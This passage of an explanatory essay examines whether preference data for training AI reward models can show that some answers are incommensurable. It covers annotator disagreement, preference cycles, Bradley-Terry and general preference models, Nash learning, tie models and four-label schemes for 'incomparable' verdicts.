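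Anonymous comparisons cannot show whether annotators have different fixed priorities or each annotator's priorities shift. They may not even show which rankings the group contains. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. The annotators split evenly on every pair, as they would if half ranked the answers B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying annotator types requires rankings of at least three answers.

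Some disagreement may not reflect preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that survey respondents often answer questions on which they have no opinion. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their choices can still be consistent, so asking them again would not reveal the misunderstanding. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the possibility that people who choose different answers agree that both are fine.

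Disagreement is better evidence of incommensurability on Rabinowicz's account, where two answers can be incommensurable even if every annotator has a firm favourite, as long as it is reasonable to prefer either one. We should then expect lasting disagreement among careful, well-informed people who understand the question in the same way, though they might still disagree because some of them are wrong.

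### Which disagreements could be about incommensurable answers?

Disagreements caused by errors are the least likely to show that two answers can't be ranked. If one annotator missed a false statement, pointing it out should settle the disagreement, unless the error is trivial and the answer is better in other ways. Disagreements caused by unclear prompts are also unlikely to show this. One prompt in HelpSteer2 told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described itself as a server, while the other imitated the server's command line. If the annotators knew what the user wanted, they would probably find one answer clearly better.

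When annotators disagree about length, format or complexity, which answer is better depends largely on the reader. A physics student and a child need different explanations of Schrödinger's cat, but for each of them one explanation may be plainly better. A single reader could still find some pairs of answers hard to compare, because they might value both the thoroughness of the long answer and the time saved by the short one.

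Disagreements about aesthetic taste and refusals are the best candidates for values that resist complete ranking. One prompt in MultiPref was a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and two good nonsense poems may be as hard to rank on wit and rhythm as Mozart and Michelangelo are on creativity. Another was a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Complying is more useful and refusing is more cautious, and an annotator might find no correct way to weigh usefulness against caution. But many people are sure whether a model should comply with requests like this, so the annotators' disagreement could just as easily be a moral one.

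A study could separate these possibilities by removing the ordinary causes of disagreement one at a time:

1. Tell every annotator who the user is, what they want and what "better" means, and point out any errors. Splits caused by unclear prompts, different readers or missed mistakes should shrink.
2. Keep a record of who chose what, and look for stable personal tastes, such as a preference for short answers.
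3. On the remaining pairs, use the repeat and small-improvement tests from the last section to find individuals who can't rank the two answers.
4. Ask those who never switch whether choosing the other answer would be a mistake. If well-informed people on both sides say it wouldn't, the answers may be incommensurable even though nobody found the choice hard.

Asking annotators directly whether two answers are incommensurable would be quicker, but Wang notes that this assumes people can distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference.

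Researchers could start on the second step with existing data. MultiPref's 189 annotators labelled about 225 pairs each, which may be enough to estimate each person's taste for length or format and see how much of the disagreement that taste explains. The other steps need new labels, and researchers could sensibly start with the 11% of pairs that drew strong preferences on both sides.

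## What do circular preferences show?

Circular preferences show that no single score per answer can reproduce a set of choices. They do not show that anyone found a pair impossible to rank. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, every pair has a winner, so the preferences are complete but not transitive. This is the reverse of the problem with the blunt and gentle answers. Many apparent cycles come from mixing consistent rankings, which may belong to different people or to one person at different times.

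### Why no score fits a cycle

Suppose the cancer patient could get a third reply, which asks how much they want to know before it says anything else. A third of the annotators hold each of these rankings, from best to worst:

- blunt, gentle, asking
- gentle, asking, blunt
- asking, blunt, gentle

Two thirds of annotators then prefer blunt to gentle, two thirds prefer gentle to asking, and two thirds prefer asking to blunt. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, called a *Condorcet cycle* after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the paradox in 1785.

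In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the choice, log(p / (1 − p)). Going round the loop, the gaps must cancel, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(r(blunt) − r(gentle)) + (r(gentle) − r(asking)) + (r(asking) − r(blunt)) = 0

A two-thirds majority means odds of 2 to 1, so each of the three choices has log-odds of log 2. Their sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, which no set of scores can produce. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same figures to illustrate this loop condition in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

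If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If they don't, the result depends on which pairs they saw, as Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose nobody compared asking with blunt. The model would score blunt 0.69 above gentle and gentle 0.69 above asking, so it would predict that 80% of annotators prefer blunt to asking, when 67% actually prefer asking. If a different pair were missing, a different answer would come first.

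Preferences can break the loop condition without forming a cycle. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the majority ranks them A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.41 instead of 0. The phone-number example also broke the condition without a cycle, with a sum of 1.1. Incommensurable answers can therefore fail to fit the Bradley-Terry formula even when preferences are not circular, so a poor fit is not evidence of a cycle.

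A cycle is a bigger problem because it rules out every scoring rule, not just this formula. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, ties aside, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that checking sets of three is enough to detect a cycle. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Then either C beats A, and A, B and C form a cycle, or A beats C, and A, C and D form one.

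### Circular choices by one person

The best-known evidence that individuals can have circular preferences is the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of gambles from a series of five. The first paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24, the next paid $4.75 with a chance of 8 in 24, and so on down to $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. Some people chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series, so their preferences formed a circle.

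Each of Tversky's eight subjects compared every pair 20 times. He had picked them from 18 volunteers because a preliminary session suggested that they might make circular choices, so the experiment could show that such choices happen, but not how common they are. The evidence that they happen weakened in 1985, when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne re-analysed the data with a corrected statistical test. They found that only one of the eight had departed from transitivity by more than chance could explain.

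Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data in 2011, along with more than 20 other studies. They argued that a reliable cycle in someone's repeated choices doesn't necessarily mean that their preferences are circular. If someone's ranking changes from one occasion to another, their choices can form a Condorcet cycle when counted, as the votes of people with different rankings can. They found that the data from many of the studies were consistent with transitive preferences that vary in this way.

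Researchers can test the pooling explanation because it limits how strong a cycle can be. In any one ranking, at most two of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, so in any mix of rankings, the percentages that agree with each statement add up to at most 200%. The cycle among the three replies, with 67% on each pair, is at this limit. If 75% chose each winner, the total would be 225%, and pooling could explain the cycle only if the mix of rankings changed from one pair to the next.

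Language models can be inconsistent in the same way. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes models forced to choose repeatedly between the same items. Their combined choices can form cycles, and a statistical model with several orderings can recover the consistent patterns behind them. This matters for reward modelling because language models now do some of the annotation.

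On the permissible-preference view, a cycle could be a sign of incommensurable options after all, if people draw on different permissible rankings when they choose. Hájek and Rabinowicz's circle of "almost better" answers was a Condorcet cycle with permissible rankings in place of voters. But the annotator torn between informing and comforting would not produce a cycle. In the changing-weight formula, the annotator more often chooses whichever answer in a pair is ahead at the average weight, and a single weight gives a single ranking. It takes at least three values to make such an annotator's choices circular. A developer who finds no cycles therefore can't conclude that annotators could rank everything.

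### How common are cycles?

Cycles among three answers need not be very rare. Liu and colleagues considered every possible mix of the six rankings of three answers and found by simulation that about 6% of these mixes produce a cycle.

With more answers, cycles become hard to avoid. Suppose three annotators each rank the answers completely at random. On any three answers, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or one in 18. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 answers it is over 99%. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, with three or more annotators, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as an effect of adding annotators, but the theorem is about adding answers.

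The theorem makes the strong assumption that each annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers, drawn independently at random. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, better answers have larger weights and tend to rank higher, but the ratio between the largest and smallest weights has a fixed limit. Real annotators agree on a great deal, for instance that an accurate survival figure is better than an invented one, and such agreement makes cycles rarer. The theorem also guarantees only that some cycle exists, so among 300 answers, the cycle might involve just three that no chatbot would give.

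Their second result matters more for what a chatbot says. A *Condorcet winner* is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, and one can exist even if the answers below it form a cycle. Under the same assumptions, the chance that one exists also falls towards zero as answers are added, though much more slowly. With three annotators, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

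Measurements on real chatbot answers are scarce. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used language models as judges on public preference datasets and counted cases where the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, which would include ties between A and C. A small Llama 3 model did this in 10.8% of samples overall, and in 8.5% when judging how well answers followed instructions. If it had flipped a coin for every pair, a quarter of all sets of three would have formed cycles, so its choices were far from random. There seem to be no comparable figures for human annotators, a serious gap because cycles are the usual argument for replacing reward models.

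Some of the cycles are probably mistakes. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved results in choosing answers, ranking models and fine-tuning, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. That is plausible, but a ranking of models has to be a single order, so removing cycles might improve the ranking even if some of them were genuine.

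Cycles among chatbots are even weaker evidence, because they can appear on a leaderboard even when a single score ranks every answer perfectly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which each answer has a quality from 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. One chatbot gives answers of quality 2, 4 or 9 at random, another 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine.

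### A more detailed model can expose more conflict

A reward model first turns the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then computes a score from that list. Two answers with the same representation must therefore get the same score. Dong and colleagues show that this affects which cycles the model must handle.

A reward model's avoidable loss can be split into two parts: the *embedding loss*, which comes from failing to tell answers apart, and the *agreement cost*, which comes from forcing the remaining comparisons into one set of scores. A richer representation reduces the first but can increase the second, because it reveals conflicts that a cruder one had averaged out.

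Suppose the representation of the three replies to the patient records only whether a reply is direct, and treats blunt and asking as the same. Blunt beats gentle 67% of the time and asking beats gentle 33% of the time, so the two average out to 50% and the cycle disappears. The model is wrong about every pair, with a loss of 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. A representation that separates all three replies has no embedding loss. But the scores still have to be equal, so the total loss is again 0.057, and all of it is now agreement cost.

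Dong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size.

If a richer representation keeps everything in the cruder one, it can reproduce any scores the cruder one allows, so with perfect fitting its total loss cannot be higher. The last finding, that a middle size is best, must therefore come from imperfect fitting or from representations that don't build on one another in this way. The agreement cost also includes every violation of the loop condition, not just cycles, so the phone-number example would add to it. The experiments support the more modest claim that a more detailed reward model will not remove the conflict.

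### The defence from one label per comparison

A reward model fitted to everyone's labels follows the Borda count, which is why it ranked Y first in the last section although X beat both rivals head to head. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models work despite handling majorities badly because developers rarely collect everyone's labels and usually pay one annotator per comparison.

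With one label per pair, every comparison is a 100% win for one side. Suppose annotators compare every pair of answers once, and one answer wins all its comparisons. It has more wins than any other, so the fitted model ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues prove this. They also prove that if the labels fit a single order, the model recovers it. If three answers form a cycle, the model gives them equal scores.

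The result is correct, but it applies to the winner in the labels, which may not be the answer most people prefer. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer X to Y and 60% prefer X to Z. If a different random person labels each pair, X wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. The proof also needs a label for every pair. Xiao and colleagues point to InstructGPT, whose annotators ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. But someone who ranks all the answers at once will not normally record a cycle, so the data can't show whether their preferences are circular.

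They propose that developers who do collect several labels per pair take a majority vote first and train on the result. X would then have two wins, Y one and Z none. The method ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. But it counts a 51% majority as much as a unanimous one, so a nearly even split, which might have indicated a hard choice, is treated as a clear win.

### Scoring pairs instead of answers

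The simplest alternative to single scores is a model that reads two answers together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. It can represent a cycle among three answers because its predictions for the three pairs don't have to match a single ranking. But its prediction may change when the two answers swap places, and comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 readings.

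Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model. It reads each answer once and gives it a list of numbers. In the smallest version the list has two numbers, (a, b) for the first answer and (c, d) for the second, and the first answer's lead is

s = ad − bc

Swapping the answers turns s into −s, a property called skew symmetry, so the two probabilities add up to 100%. If every answer's second number is 1, the formula becomes a − c, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

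The model can represent a cycle by treating the answers as points on a circle of radius 1, where each answer beats any other less than half a turn ahead of it. If blunt, gentle and asking are a third of a turn apart, each beats the next by 0.87, which gives it a 70% chance of being chosen over that answer. With longer lists of numbers, the model can represent any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 100%.

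Zhang and colleagues tested their model on artificial cycles. They took answers already rated separately on qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and used a different quality to choose the winner of each of three pairs. Their model predicted 100% of these choices, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry. They describe the Bradley-Terry results as little better than guessing, though it could have scored at most 67% on complete cycles, because no ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The test shows that the new model can represent cycles, but not that people choose this way, since the cycles came from changing the criterion between comparisons.

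On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model scored 82.3% against Bradley-Terry's 74.9% with a small base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with a larger one. Chatbots trained with the new model also won more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons. But they wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness in the design. Three answers spaced evenly round a circle leave no position from which a fourth could beat them all, because no half-turn contains all three. Longer lists make room, but for any fixed length some cycle will again leave none. A general preference model might therefore fail to represent an excellent answer that beats three others which form a cycle. Their remedy is to add an ordinary score to the circular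 part:

s = r(A) − r(B) + circular part

The hybrid model's circular part has a maximum size, so a response with a high enough score always wins. On RewardBench 2, a harder test, the hybrid scored 57.6% with the small base model, against 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger base model, it scored 71.0% and the other two tied at 70.1%. Huang and colleagues highlight the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally valid answers, but with the larger base model that lead was 74.5% to 73.5%, which looks like one extra question out of about a hundred.

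They also trained chatbots with the hybrid and a new training schedule, which leaves out the circular part at first and adds it gradually. These chatbots won 46.8% of comparisons on a test of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for those trained with a Bradley-Terry model and an older schedule.

None of these gains is good evidence that human preferences are circular. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick out the better answer, which it can do by giving each answer a single score. A more flexible model might do this better for reasons unrelated to circular preferences. When Huang and colleagues inspected their hybrid model, they found signs that the part meant to capture circular preferences had learned some of the ordinary ranking.

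### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

A model of pairs does not say which answer a chatbot should give, because in a cycle every answer loses to another. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, from Google DeepMind, treats the problem as a game. Two players each choose a policy, which is a rule for answering prompts that may involve chance, and each tries to give the answer that people prefer. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy:

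max over π, min over π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

In practice, a penalty keeps each policy close to a reference model, as in ordinary RLHF. Without the penalty, no other policy beats the equilibrium policy on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) links this to voting theory, where the same idea is called a maximal lottery.

In the cycle with 67% on each pair, the equilibrium is to give each reply a third of the time. Now suppose that 70% prefer blunt to gentle, 60% prefer gentle to asking, and 60% prefer asking to blunt. A Bradley-Terry model ranks blunt first because it wins the most comparisons overall. The equilibrium, however, is to give the asking reply half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Asking gets the largest share because an opponent gains most by playing blunt against gentle, and only asking beats blunt.

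Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, the equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. They present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when no answer beats all the others. An answer that wins every comparison by 51% to 49% would be the only one given. When the equilibrium chooses among answers at random, two patients who ask the same question may get quite different replies, which Pásztor and colleagues consider a drawback where consistency matters.

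Nash learning is also harder to carry out. Zeng and colleagues note that training has to make cautious updates for the final policy to converge. Convergence is easier to guarantee for an average of all the policies from training, but *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) points out that storing and running that average would take enormous resources.

Several newer methods build on the idea. Pásztor and colleagues have one policy answer first and a second policy try to improve its answer. In their experiments, the second policy beat both RLHF and Nash learning, while the first did about as well as Nash learning. When preferences form a cycle, the second policy can always find an answer preferred to the last one, so repeated revision leads back to the first answer. Pásztor and colleagues see this as a way to show a user all the reasonable options.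 *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) focuses on choosing which comparisons to ask for, since each one costs money, and reports better results than RLHF and earlier Nash methods for the same amount of computing.

How much any of this helps should depend on how circular preferences are. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove that when the circular part is small, Nash learning gives a result close to ordinary RLHF. The first step of a natural training procedure gives almost the same result as RLHF with each answer's average lead as its reward, and the circular part matters only from the second step. It is hard to know whether the extra trouble is worthwhile without measuring how often cycles occur among human annotators.

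### Every pair still gets a probability

These methods drop transitivity but keep completeness. Suppose A counts as at least as good as B when the model gives A at least a 50% chance of being chosen over B. The chances of A and B add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. A is therefore always better than B, worse than B, or equally good, and the model cannot represent the two as incommensurable.

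They do handle the phone-number example better than a reward model does. A general preference model with long enough lists can fit all three results exactly, so it doesn't have to rank B above or below A and A+. Nash learning, without its penalty, would then stop giving A, because A+ beats it. Any mixture of A+ and B would be a valid solution, since neither beats the other.

But a prediction of 50% is as ambiguous as an even split among annotators. A developer could check for a true tie by also testing the model on slightly improved versions, but its predictions would be unreliable unless the training data included such comparisons.

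## Can a model learn from the answer "these cannot be compared"?

A model can in principle learn from this answer if annotators have a label for it and the model does not treat that label as a tie. A model published in 2026 distinguishes the label from a tie, but it has so far learned only from a simulated annotator in a small grid world. It is unclear how reliably people would use the label.

### What a tie button teaches

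The classic extensions of the Bradley-Terry model add one outcome, the tie. In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned that a judge may fail to notice a small difference. In their model, an option wins only if its perceived lead passes a threshold, and anything smaller is a tie. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between the two possible winners and makes a tie most likely when the scores are equal. If g is A's lead over B, or r(A) − r(B), then

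P(A better) = exp(g/2) / D

P(B better) = exp(−g/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D

where D is the sum of the three numerators and ν sets how readily people declare a tie. With ν at 2, answers with equal scores tie half the time. A lead of 2 lowers this to 39%, and a lead of 6 to 9%.

Developers often discard ties. Meta's team, for example, dropped pairs of similar responses when training Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both formulas into direct preference optimisation, so that training moves two answers' implicit rewards apart after a win and together after a tie. Adding tied pairs to the ordinary method, which has to treat one answer in each pair as the winner, made translations and summaries worse. The versions with a tie outcome avoided this decline.

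But no annotator had labeled these pairs as ties. For translation, Chen and colleagues took the two candidates with the closest automatic quality scores, and for summaries, the pair to which a trained model gave the closest rewards. The pairs were nearly equal on a single score, so the results are weak evidence about answers that are good in very different ways.

Annotators may also press the tie button when they find two answers incommensurable. A small improvement to one answer would break a tie between equally good answers, but not this kind of tie. Suppose everyone prefers A+, the blunt answer with the phone number, to A, the plain blunt answer, but presses "tie" when comparing either one with B, the gentle answer. With ν at 2, Davidson's model fits these labels best with scores of 1.51 for A+, 0 for B and −1.51 for A. It predicts that 46% of annotators will prefer B to A and only 43%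 will call them a tie, although everyone called them a tie.

A larger ν would let the model fit all three labels, as the curve with a flat stretch could in the second section. But the model would fail if the gentle answer also had a clearly improved version, because it would then have to predict that one of the improved answers beats the original version of the other, as with the raises for the lawyer and the clarinettist.

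### A set of utilities

Aumann's single utility function respected every preference but could not show which pairs had none. A *multi-utility representation* solves this by using a set of utility functions, U, and requiring them to agree:

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U

A is better than B if every function gives A at least as high a value as B and at least one gives it a higher value. The two are equally good if every function gives them the same value, and incommensurable if some functions give A a higher value and others give B a higher one.

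Suppose U contains one utility for informing and one for comforting.

| Option | Informing | Comforting |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer (A) | 4 | 1 |
| Improved blunt answer (A+) | 5 | 2 |
| Gentle answer (B) | 1 | 4 |
| Asking how much the patient wants to know | 3 | 3 |
| Coin flip between A and B, on average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A+ is better than A, but both are incommensurable with B, so the small improvement does not make A+ better than B. The reply that asks a question is incommensurable with both A and B, but it is better than choosing between them by coin flip.

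For a finite list of options, such a set exists for any transitive ranking, however many pairs it leaves uncompared. Give each option x its own utility function, which assigns 1 to every option at least as good as x and 0 to the rest. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity every function that gives B a 1 also gives A a 1. If it isn't, B's own function gives B a 1 and A a 0. Adding up an option's values across these functions gives the number of options it is at least as good as. This is the single score used earlier to represent complete rankings, and it compares every pair, including those the original ranking left uncompared.

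Gambles need a stronger theorem. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) showed that, under a technical condition on the prizes, a set of utility functions can represent preferences over gambles that satisfy all the standard axioms except completeness. One gamble is at least as good as another when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The set is unique only in a certain sense, because some changes, such as adding the average of informing and comforting to U, leave every comparison the same.

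### Equal options are interchangeable

If preferences can have gaps, an observer needs a way to tell a gap from indifference. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that choices can reveal the difference. Economists usually assume that if someone has ever chosen A when B was available, then they will accept A whenever both are available and they would accept B. Someone who finds the blunt and gentle answers incommensurable breaks this rule. They accept either A or B when these are the only options, but once A+ is added, they accept A+ or B but not A. Eliaz and Ok relaxed the rule to allow this. Someone who considered A and B equally good would accept only A+ once it was added.

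*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) applied the method to repeated choices. In one of its examples, a person chooses x half the time when the alternative is y, and half the time when it is z, but always chooses y over z. Indifference cannot explain this, because if x were equal to both y and z, then y and z would be equal to each other. This is the small-improvement test, with B as x, A+ as y and A as z.

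Ok and Tserenjigmid's method looks only at whether a person ever chooses an option, not how often. They point out that it therefore treats a 99-to-1 split the same as an even one, and that anyone who sometimes chooses every option would be classified as indifferent. That would include annotators who occasionally make mistakes and anyone who chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, a developer would have to compare how often each option is chosen, or ask annotators directly.

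### Four labels

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) have an expert compare two sequences of actions and choose one of the four verdicts from the first section, the last two of which are labelled "equivalent" and "incomparable". They treat an "incomparable" verdict as evidence that two objectives conflict, whereas the usual practice is to discard such pairs as errors. They recognise that the verdict can also reflect missing information or an ambiguous question, but set those cases aside.

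They assume that the expert has several utilities and that the label depends on how the two options differ on each of them. A suitable model must then make the right label the most likely one in three kinds of extreme case:

- If one option is far ahead on every utility, the label is that it is better.
- If the options do not differ on any utility, the label is "equivalent".
- If each option is far ahead on some utility, by equal amounts, the label is "incomparable".

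The Bradley-Terry loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the gap between scores, so a simple enough reward model can reach the best fit by repeatedly lowering the loss. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more utilities, no model can meet the modest requirements above and also have a convex loss for every label.

The proof works because a convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat. Let A lead B by x on informing and trail by x on comforting. At x = 0 the answers are equal, while very large positive and negative values of x both mean severe conflict. Suppose the loss for every label is convex.

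1. "Incomparable" is the most likely of the four labels at both ends, so its probability there is above a quarter and its loss levels off. The loss must therefore be flat, which gives the label the same probability, p, for every x.
2. At x = 0, "equivalent" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is less than a half. At the ends, "equivalent" must fade to zero. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would make it at least as likely there as at x = 0, and so more likely than "incomparable".
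3. The two preference labels share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Neither can reach p, so each stays above 1 − 2p, which is more than zero. Their losses also level off, so they are flat too.
4. With three labels constant, "equivalent" must be constant as well. It is zero at the ends, so it is zero at x = 0, where it should be the most likely label.

Training can therefore get stuck at a fit that isn't the best. Drago and colleagues bound the error of such a fit, but part of the bound grows with the share of "incomparable" labels and doesn't shrink with more data. For two utilities, they give a way to find the best fit, assuming each utility is a weighted sum of known features. The risk of getting stuck matters less for developers of large reward models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights anyway.

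### The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model

Their own model gives each of the four labels a score. The probability of a label is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials.

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | Half the sum of the differences |
| Second is better | Minus half the sum of the differences |
| Equivalent | α |
| Incomparable | γ × spread + β |

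Each difference is the first option's lead on one utility, and the spread measures how unequal these leads are. With two utilities, the spread is the distance between the leads divided by √2, so leads of 3 and −3 have a spread of 6/√2, or about 4.24. The constants α and β set how readily the expert uses the last two labels, and γ sets how sensitive the expert is to conflict.

With the settings from the grid-world test (α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5), the model gives these probabilities, rounded to whole percentages:

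| Pair | Leads | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt against gentle | 3, −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| Improved blunt against gentle | 4, −2 | 19% | 3% | 19% | 59% |
| Improved blunt against blunt | 1, 1 | 40% | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| A reply scoring 4 and 4 against one scoring 1 and 1 | 3, 3 | 84% | under 1% | 11% | 4% |

The leads in the first and last pairs are the same size, but they conflict in the first pair and agree in the last. The model also handles the small improvement well, since the phone number lowers the chance of "incomparable" only from 64% to 59%.

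With only one utility, the spread is always zero. Setting β to minus infinity then removes the fourth label and leaves Davidson's model, with ν equal to exp(α). Setting α to minus infinity as well leaves the Bradley-Terry model.

Bradley-Terry still holds for the clear preferences in the larger model. However many utilities there are, the odds of "first better" against "second better" depend only on the difference between the options' totals. A developer who kept only the clear preferences could therefore fit them just as well with one score per answer. All the evidence of conflict is in the other labels, which developers usually discard.

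The model can treat a lopsided conflict, such as Wang's choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, as an easy choice rather than a case of incommensurability. With the settings above, "first better" becomes more likely than "incomparable" once an option's lead on one utility is about 5.8 times its deficit on the other. An option meets this condition when it wins on every weighting that gives each utility between about 15% and 85% of the total. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's view, these could be the permissible weightings, and γ would measure the width of their range.

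The formula works less well with more utilities, because the spread also grows when an option leads by different amounts without trailing on anything. With four utilities and γ at 0.6, an option that leads by 10 on one utility and ties on the other three scores 5 for "first better" and 5.2 for "incomparable", even though it trails on none. Lowering γ to 0.55 fixes this, but then an option that is far ahead on three utilities and equally far behind on the fourth would probably get the label "better". Drago and colleagues show that some values of γ avoid both errors with two or three utilities, but none do with four or more.

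### What the labels can identify

Even unlimited labels may not reveal the utilities behind them. Drago and colleagues work out what can be recovered if each utility is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons are varied enough.

If a model has one utility, the labels determine the differences between options, as in Bradley-Terry. If it has two, the labels determine their total and how they conflict, but not the scale of the conflict, because doubling the spread and halving γ leaves every probability unchanged. The labels also don't determine which utility is informing and which is comforting, so someone has to look at the answers and name them.

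Because of this second ambiguity, the labels alone cannot show whether one answer is better on both utilities or better on one and worse on the other. For example, leads of 3 and 1 have the same total as leads of 5 and −1, but a third of the spread. If Drago and colleagues know an upper limit for γ, they fix it at or above its true value so that the learned utilities conflict no more than the real ones. With two utilities, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned utilities is then also best for some weighting of the real ones, though the method may miss some good policies.

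With three or more utilities, the total is still identifiable but the individual utilities are not, because infinitely many sets of utilities fit the labels equally well. For example, leads of 3, 0 and −3 produce the same four probabilities as leads of about 1.7, 1.7 and −3.5, because they have the same total and spread. The option is ahead on one utility in the first case and on two in the second.

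The demonstration uses a grid of 25 squares. The simulated expert compares 20-step paths and has two aims, to reach a target in the bottom right corner and to stay near the top row. Time spent on one aim leaves less for the other. The model learned from 5,000 comparisons and, averaged over ten runs, recovered the first aim almost exactly and the general pattern of the second. When Drago and colleagues added a third aim, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two utilities, as their theory predicts.

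The simulated expert produced its labels with the same formula that the model was fitting, and the model was given the correct value of γ. The test therefore illustrates the mathematics but offers no evidence about how people use the fourth label. Drago and colleagues leave irrational experts and experts who follow other formulas to future work.

They also assume that the number of objectives is known, reasoning that an engineer has to know which criteria matter. That is reasonable for a car that trades speed against safety, but comforting a patient could be one objective or several, such as showing sympathy and not causing alarm. A developer could try different numbers and see which best predicts new labels. But finding the smallest number of utilities that reproduces a given partial ranking is computationally hard. Even checking whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method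 stays fast as the list of options grows.

### Would annotators use the label correctly?

Wang doubts that an "incommensurable" button would work. Few people have the concept, and distinguishing it from indifference and uncertainty takes careful thought, which is hard to expect of a whole population. Developers could train a small group of experts to do it, but the labels would then represent only those experts' values. Wang also thinks behaviour alone can't clearly separate incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty.

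The objection is weaker for indifference than for uncertainty. Eliaz and Ok's method uses behaviour to distinguish indifference from indecision, at least for people who choose carefully. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) describes an attempt to do this with 282 people, who could choose several gift-card bundles from each menu. Nielsen and Rigotti's untrained participants also distinguished "the same" from "I don't know", but "I don't know" could still reflect missing facts.

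Annotators may not need the concept at all if the screen turns the earlier tests for missing facts and small improvements into simple questions. When someone says that neither answer is clearly better, it could follow up with:

1. Is there anything about this patient that would settle the choice if you knew it?
2. If the blunt answer also gave a specialist nurse's phone number, would it then be better than the gentle one?
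3. If the gentle answer gave the number instead, would it then be better than the blunt one?

As before, a yes to the first question suggests uncertainty. After a no, two yeses suggest a tie and two noes suggest that the answers are incommensurable. One yes and one no suggest that one answer was already slightly better. These questions require no philosophical training, so the developer would not have to rely on a few experts.

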